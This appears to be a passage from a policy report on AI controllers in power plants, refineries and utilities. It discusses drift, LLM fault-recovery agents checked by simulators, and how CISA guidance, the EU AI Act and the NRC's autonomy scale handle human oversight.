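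Drift can make a learned controller unreliable before the next shutdown. The neural network at the thermal power plant described earlier failed within about three months, and *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a review, notes that learned cooling control has degraded in the field as conditions changed. A plant therefore also needs to track prediction errors while it is running and have a fallback condition for returning control to the conventional system.

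### Newer deployments

At Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, several learned controllers together run a process that removes acid gases from natural gas. Their supplier, Yokogawa (2025), reports that the plant uses 10% to 15% less steam and amine (the liquid that absorbs the gases) and about 5% less electricity. The company introduced the controllers in three phases and connected them to the plant's existing safety functions.

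These are Yokogawa's own initial results, published while a detailed evaluation was still under way. The company also reports a significant decrease in manual intervention, which implies that operators still step in sometimes. Knowing why they do so would be more useful for judging the controllers' reliability than knowing the energy savings.

*Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* cites a 2025 study in which Zhan and colleagues reported savings of 14% to 21% from using reinforcement learning for cooling in a working data centre.

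Other plants use AI only for advice. At the German chemicals business Evonik Oxeno, operators review a model's recommendations before changing anything. Chemical Processing's *Evonik Applies AI Models to Live C4 Plant Operations* reports that average daily steam use in one distillation process fell by 6% after the company introduced the system in late 2024. The company is now developing ways to send the results to its control systems automatically, which would remove the operators' review unless Evonik Oxeno keeps an approval step.

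In a pilot at a TotalEnergies refinery in Texas, Honeywell's control room assistant forecast five potential events an average of 12 minutes before the alarms, according to BIC Magazine's *TotalEnergies pilots control room AI*. Twelve minutes is useful to an operator, but nobody can calculate the precision of the forecasts without a count of false alarms. Honeywell's system for the Dangote refinery in Nigeria is still planned, and the company's figure of more than $60 million a year in benefits is a preliminary estimate (Chemical Processing's *Honeywell Launches AI Platform at Dangote Refinery*).

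### Language-model agents

Large language model agents, which can read manuals and call other software, are still mostly demonstrations in this field. In *From Detection to Action*, Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026) tested a group of these agents on recovering from faults in two simulated processes, a mixing unit and a chemical reactor.

When the monitoring software detects a fault, language-model agents look up how the affected equipment connects to the rest of the plant and propose a recovery plan. A simulator tests the plan, and fixed rules check it against the plant's interlocks and operating limits. If the plan fails, the agents try again, and if they cannot find an acceptable plan in time, a separate safety system takes over. With two small models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, the agents found valid recovery actions quickly enough for both processes.

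The best part of this design is that a check outside the language model determines whether the model's plan is safe. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026), by the same team, makes this a general rule for every proposal before any equipment moves. But the check depends on the accuracy of the simulator and the plant records. If a crew replaces a valve during a shutdown and nobody updates the simulator and records, a dangerous plan could pass. The simulator therefore needs revalidation after maintenance as much as the controller does.

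In *Large Language Models for Control* (2025), language models control a small test greenhouse with real sensors and equipment, but a mistake there does far less damage than one in a refinery.

Maintenance planning seems a safer place to start, because a person can read the plan before work begins. Patel and Zhou (2025), in *AssetOpsBench*, test agents in a simulated environment on more than 140 questions based on real industrial situations. A later version has 467 scenarios. *Knowledge Graphs as the Missing Data Layer for LLM-Based Industrial Asset Operations* (2026) reports that the agents' failures are concentrated in counting across documents, combining data from several sources and working out how pieces of equipment are related.

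A planner preparing for a shutdown might ask which pumps have had repeated seal failures since the last one, and which of those share a cooling line. If an AI agent answers and overlooks a work order, a failing pump could stay off the maintenance list until the next shutdown, perhaps years later. It would be safer to get the failure counts from an ordinary database query and use the agent to summarise technicians' notes and draft the schedule.

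## What governments require of human oversight in infrastructure

Governments have begun to set out how people should supervise AI in infrastructure, mostly in general terms. Security agencies in seven countries have published voluntary advice. The European Union's AI Act will bind some operators from December 2027. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has drawn up a scale of AI autonomy to help plan its reviews. A practical rule has to specify who checks the AI, how often, against what measure, and what happens when it fails.

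### Advice from the security agencies

In December 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies, including Australia's, issued voluntary guidance titled *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers that monitor and run physical equipment. The guidance deals mainly with machine learning, language models and AI agents, though operators may apply it to statistical methods too.

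The agencies hold people responsible for safety, however much of the work a machine does. When software only makes recommendations, they suggest that staff use the plant's existing procedure for approving changes. When software adjusts equipment itself, a problem can grow before an operator notices, so the agencies want companies to limit such control unless a person is in the loop. The Yokkaichi controller appears to conflict with that advice because it moves valves for months without anyone approving each move.

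Their strongest warning is about language models, which can produce plausible but false information and "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". The fault-recovery agents in the previous section are consistent with this warning only if the simulator and the fixed rules, not the language model, determine whether a plan is safe.

The agencies warn that a model can drift when its input data differ from its training data or when a plant changes its process. They advise operators to set thresholds for returning to conventional automation or manual control, but leave the numbers to each operator. One of their examples is a maintenance model whose downtime predictions are checked statistically for outliers. That check would catch a sudden jump, but probably not a model that had learned to treat slow deterioration as normal, because its predictions would stay steady.

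The agencies expect staff who rely on AI to lose some of their ability to run equipment by hand. They recommend training people to check the software's output against other evidence, such as a vibration sensor, a voltage reading or their own senses. This is good advice because a reviewer who sees only the software's own data will often repeat its mistakes. But the agencies do not suggest how often operators should practise manual control.

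Under the more specific advice on contracts, a company should require its vendor to disclose which AI features a product contains and report any sign that the AI can give improper advice. The company should also specify when AI features can be switched off, and keep the ability to do so itself. Without that ability, a plant has no fallback from the vendor's model, even if its written procedures include one.

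CISA and its partners also want operators to know how many false alarms and misses to expect, and how the number of false alarms compares with the number of real faults. Yet their worked example, in which a fictional company wants AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead, leaves out misses. The only risk it lists is that faulty predictions could lead crews to replace equipment too early. Its measures of success are 25% less downtime, 15% lower maintenance costs and a 10% improvement in overall equipment effectiveness.

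None of these measures is a detection rate. Suppose the company's generators fail 20 times a year, and each failure causes the same downtime. A model that prevented five failures would meet the 25% target but miss the other 15. Meeting the target would therefore be a poor reason to cancel inspections, even though the model might be a good investment.

### When EU law treats AI as a safety component

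The AI Act reserves most of its demands for "high-risk" systems. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's briefing, sets out three conditions that infrastructure AI must meet to count as high-risk:

- its developer intends it as a safety component
- it helps to manage or operate critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity
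- its user is an organisation that a national government has designated as a critical entity

Two water companies could therefore run the same software, and only the designated one would come under the high-risk rules.

Several systems from earlier sections would fall outside this category. It covers gas but not oil, so it would exclude a model for a pipeline like Keystone. It also leaves out railways, although rail AI may be high-risk under separate product-safety rules. The Act covers only software that infers its outputs from the data it receives, so a simple temperature limit like the one in a hot-bearing detector probably does not count as AI.

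The EU amended the Act in July 2026. According to the European Parliament, the high-risk duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including these infrastructure uses, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) also narrows the term "safety component". Software has a safety function if its developer intends it to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, but not if it is meant solely to improve performance, efficiency or convenience.

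The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) apply the term to particular cases. The Commission published them in May, before the amendment became law, so they quote the older definition. However, they already describe a safety function much as the amendment does. The guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

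The European Commission's draft seems to contradict itself on maintenance software. It lists the detection of worn parts as a safety function if neglecting the maintenance could directly lead to physical harm. But its examples of software that is not high-risk include predictive maintenance for roads and gas pipelines. The Commission reasons that the road software is one precaution among several, and that a gas pipeline's existing safety systems work independently of the software.

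These positions are compatible if the test is whether something else would prevent the harm, and the draft does tell developers to consider backups. But the gas example is too lenient. Leak detectors and shutdown valves work regardless of what a maintenance model predicts, but they only limit the damage from a rupture. If the model misses a crack that no other method would find, it is not just one of several precautions.

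The electricity examples are harder to defend. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a help page that still calls the guidelines a draft, treats software as high-risk if it detects anomalies to support decisions about critical functions such as shutdowns. Software that warns a control centre of an impending outage is not high-risk, because it only gives the operator more options. The Commission adds that a false warning would not cause an outage.

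That is true of false alarms, but it leaves out misses, since operators who depend on the warnings may take no precautions when no warning arrives. The European Commission does count misses and drift as failures in its chapter on product safety. The outage example also relies on the human operator, although the draft states elsewhere that a developer cannot avoid the high-risk category simply by requiring human involvement.

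### A pump, a pressure alarm and a longer inspection interval

A model that forecasts wear in a water company's pumps is probably not high-risk. If the company has spare pumps and separate pressure alarms, a worn pump mostly costs it money. The model might be high-risk if a single pump with no spare kept up the pressure that stops dirty groundwater from seeping into the mains.

The Commission's examples of high-risk systems include an AI system that serves as a pressure sensor in a drinking-water network. An alarm that compares the pressure with a fixed limit probably isn't high-risk, because it involves no AI. Both could protect the same pipe equally well, so the Act's classification depends on the technique as well as the danger.

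The Commission's infrastructure examples do not include the most troublesome of the three cases, a model that extends inspection intervals. Suppose engineers inspect a gas compressor every six months, then extend the interval to 18 months because of the model's predictions. If a fault is detectable for a year before the compressor fails, they would have had two chances to find it under the old schedule. Under the new one, a third of such faults would cause a failure before the next inspection, unless the model flagged them.

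The Commission's reason for excluding predictive maintenance does not apply to this model, which removes a safeguard rather than adding a warning to those already in place. The model also closely fits the draft's description of a safety function, because it determines when an inspection is needed. It should count as high-risk, and the final guidelines would be clearer if they included it.

A developer could try to avoid this result by describing the model as a tool for cutting maintenance costs, because the classification depends on the purpose the developer states. The European Commission partly anticipates this, in that a disclaimer does not help if the developer's sales material promotes a high-risk use. An operator that changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk also takes on the developer's legal duties. A utility that buys a pump forecast to plan its spare parts, and later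 uses it to cancel safety inspections, could take on those duties.

### What Articles 14 and 26 require

Article 14 of the Act is mainly about design. The developer of a high-risk system must make it possible for people to oversee the system effectively while it is in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it safely. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article names explicitly.

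Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to follow the developer's instructions, monitor the system and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If the organisation has reason to think the system presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and inform the developer and the authorities. Shortly before the amendments became law, McCann FitzGerald wrote that the substantive duties had not changed apart from the delay.

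Article 26 requires organisations to give their overseers authority. An organisation that expects overseers to ask permission before stopping a controller has arguably not done so. At Yokkaichi, operators who could have stopped the controller phoned to ask permission first.

The European Union's amendments did loosen a related duty on training. The original Act required organisations to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it well enough, while the new text requires them only to take measures to support the development of that understanding. The EU made the change because a strict obligation did not suit every kind of organisation and burdened small ones. That seems fair for an office using a chatbot, but less so for a control room, where a stricter duty will have to come from Article 26.

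The Act requires developers to test a high-risk system against metrics and thresholds that they set themselves beforehand, and to state the system's accuracy in its instructions. For infrastructure, developers also assess their own compliance, without an outside body.

But neither article requires anyone to measure how many of the system's mistakes the overseer catches. Making overseers aware of automation bias is a weak substitute for measuring this, since Bertović's warning to trainees made no significant difference to how they rated the software.

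Existing systems may avoid these duties for years. A system already in use before a cut-off date is exempt unless its design changes significantly, although systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The draft guidelines give the cut-off as 2 August 2026, while McCann FitzGerald gives 2 December 2027, in line with the postponed start. Learned models need retraining as equipment ages. If retraining could count as a significant change, an operator would have a reason not to retrain a model that is becoming less accurate. The Commission could remove that incentive by stating which kinds of retraining count as significant changes.

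### The nuclear regulator's levels of autonomy

The NRC set out its scale in a strategic plan for AI in 2023. It calls the levels notional, meaning that they are a planning aid and not a set of licence conditions:

| Level | Name | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | AI not used | A person |
| 1 | Insight | A person, with the machine's help |
| 2 | Collaboration | A person, who vets the machine's recommendations and carries them out |
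| 3 | Operation | The machine, under human supervision |
| 4 | Fully autonomous | The machine, without human intervention |

Higher levels of automation may need closer regulatory scrutiny because they rely less on people. This is a reasonable starting point, and it makes those running a plant state who decides.

However, one piece of software can operate at two levels. The ultrasonic screening software looks like level 2 for the signals an analyst judges, but it is closer to level 4 for data that nobody reads. A reviewer who assigned the whole system to level 2 would overlook most of the data, because people check only a small part of it.

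The degree of autonomy alone is also a poor guide to danger. A fully autonomous controller for office heating can do less harm than a bad recommendation about a reactor vessel. In a joint 2024 paper, the NRC and the Canadian and British nuclear regulators considered the consequences of a failure alongside the degree of autonomy. The same year, an NRC contractor reviewed the agency's existing guidance for gaps, including passages written on the assumption that a person will perform some action by hand.

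None of these documents sets a detection rate or a checking interval. The NRC sets such details when it approves a particular method. For example, when it approved a sensor-monitoring method that uses no AI, it specified what people must check and by when.

### General duties and measured standards

The approaches answer the four practical questions to very different degrees:

| | Who checks | How often | Against what measure | On failure |
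|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint guidance | Operators and engineers | Regularly, with no set interval | Thresholds that the operator chooses | Return to conventional automation or manual control |
| AI Act | Competent people whom the user appoints | As the developer's instructions say | The developer's stated accuracy, with no measure for the overseer | Suspend use and report the risk |
| NRC autonomy levels | A person, at levels 1 to 3 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
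| NRC approval of sensor monitoring | An analyst, a reviewer and technicians | Once per cycle, plus the backstop | A drift limit stricter than the safety calculations | Manual check of the transmitter |

There is a good argument for general duties in a law that covers many industries. A requirement to check everything monthly, for example, would be far too slow for an overheating bearing, which can destroy an axle within an hour, and pointless for a lead pipe, which will still be lead in a century. Legislators also know less than engineers about each kind of equipment, and a numerical requirement that suits today's software may be too lax for its successor.

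Fixed numerical requirements can also mislead, as the averaging of defect rates under the track waiver shows. A company that has met its requirement may stop looking for problems the number does not measure.

The argument against relying on general duties is that a company can meet them on paper. For example, two water companies might use the same high-risk model. Both appoint a trained supervisor with the authority to stop the system, and both keep the required logs. Each year the model misses 20 serious faults at each company. One supervisor has time to examine the raw readings and finds 16 of the faults. The other has 200 alerts a day to approve and finds two. The companies' compliance files could look identical, so an inspector who read only the files could not tell which company was safer.

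A strict inspector might fairly say that the second supervisor lacks the "support" that Article 26 requires. But the inspector would need evidence, and the Act does not require the company to collect any about her performance. The problem would probably become apparent after an accident.

A law can require numbers without making them the same for every operator. It can require each operator to measure how well its people and software work together, choose a review interval that suits the equipment's warning time, and state the result at which it will return to the earlier checks. A regulator can then challenge those choices and hold the operator to them. The NRC's treatment of sensors already works roughly like this, since each plant calculates its own backstops using a method the agency has approved.

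Having regulators review proposed intervals would cost more than the AI Act's present approach, because they would need engineers who could judge whether an interval was reasonable. The NRC has many such engineers and few reactors to supervise. An authority responsible for hundreds of water companies may have neither advantage, so it might start with systems that replace an existing inspection.

The EU could add such measurements through its technical standards for high-risk systems, without amending the law again. Delays to those standards were one of its reasons for amending the Act. Developers will use the standards to show that they comply, so a standard on human oversight could specify how to test an overseer, for example with planted faults.
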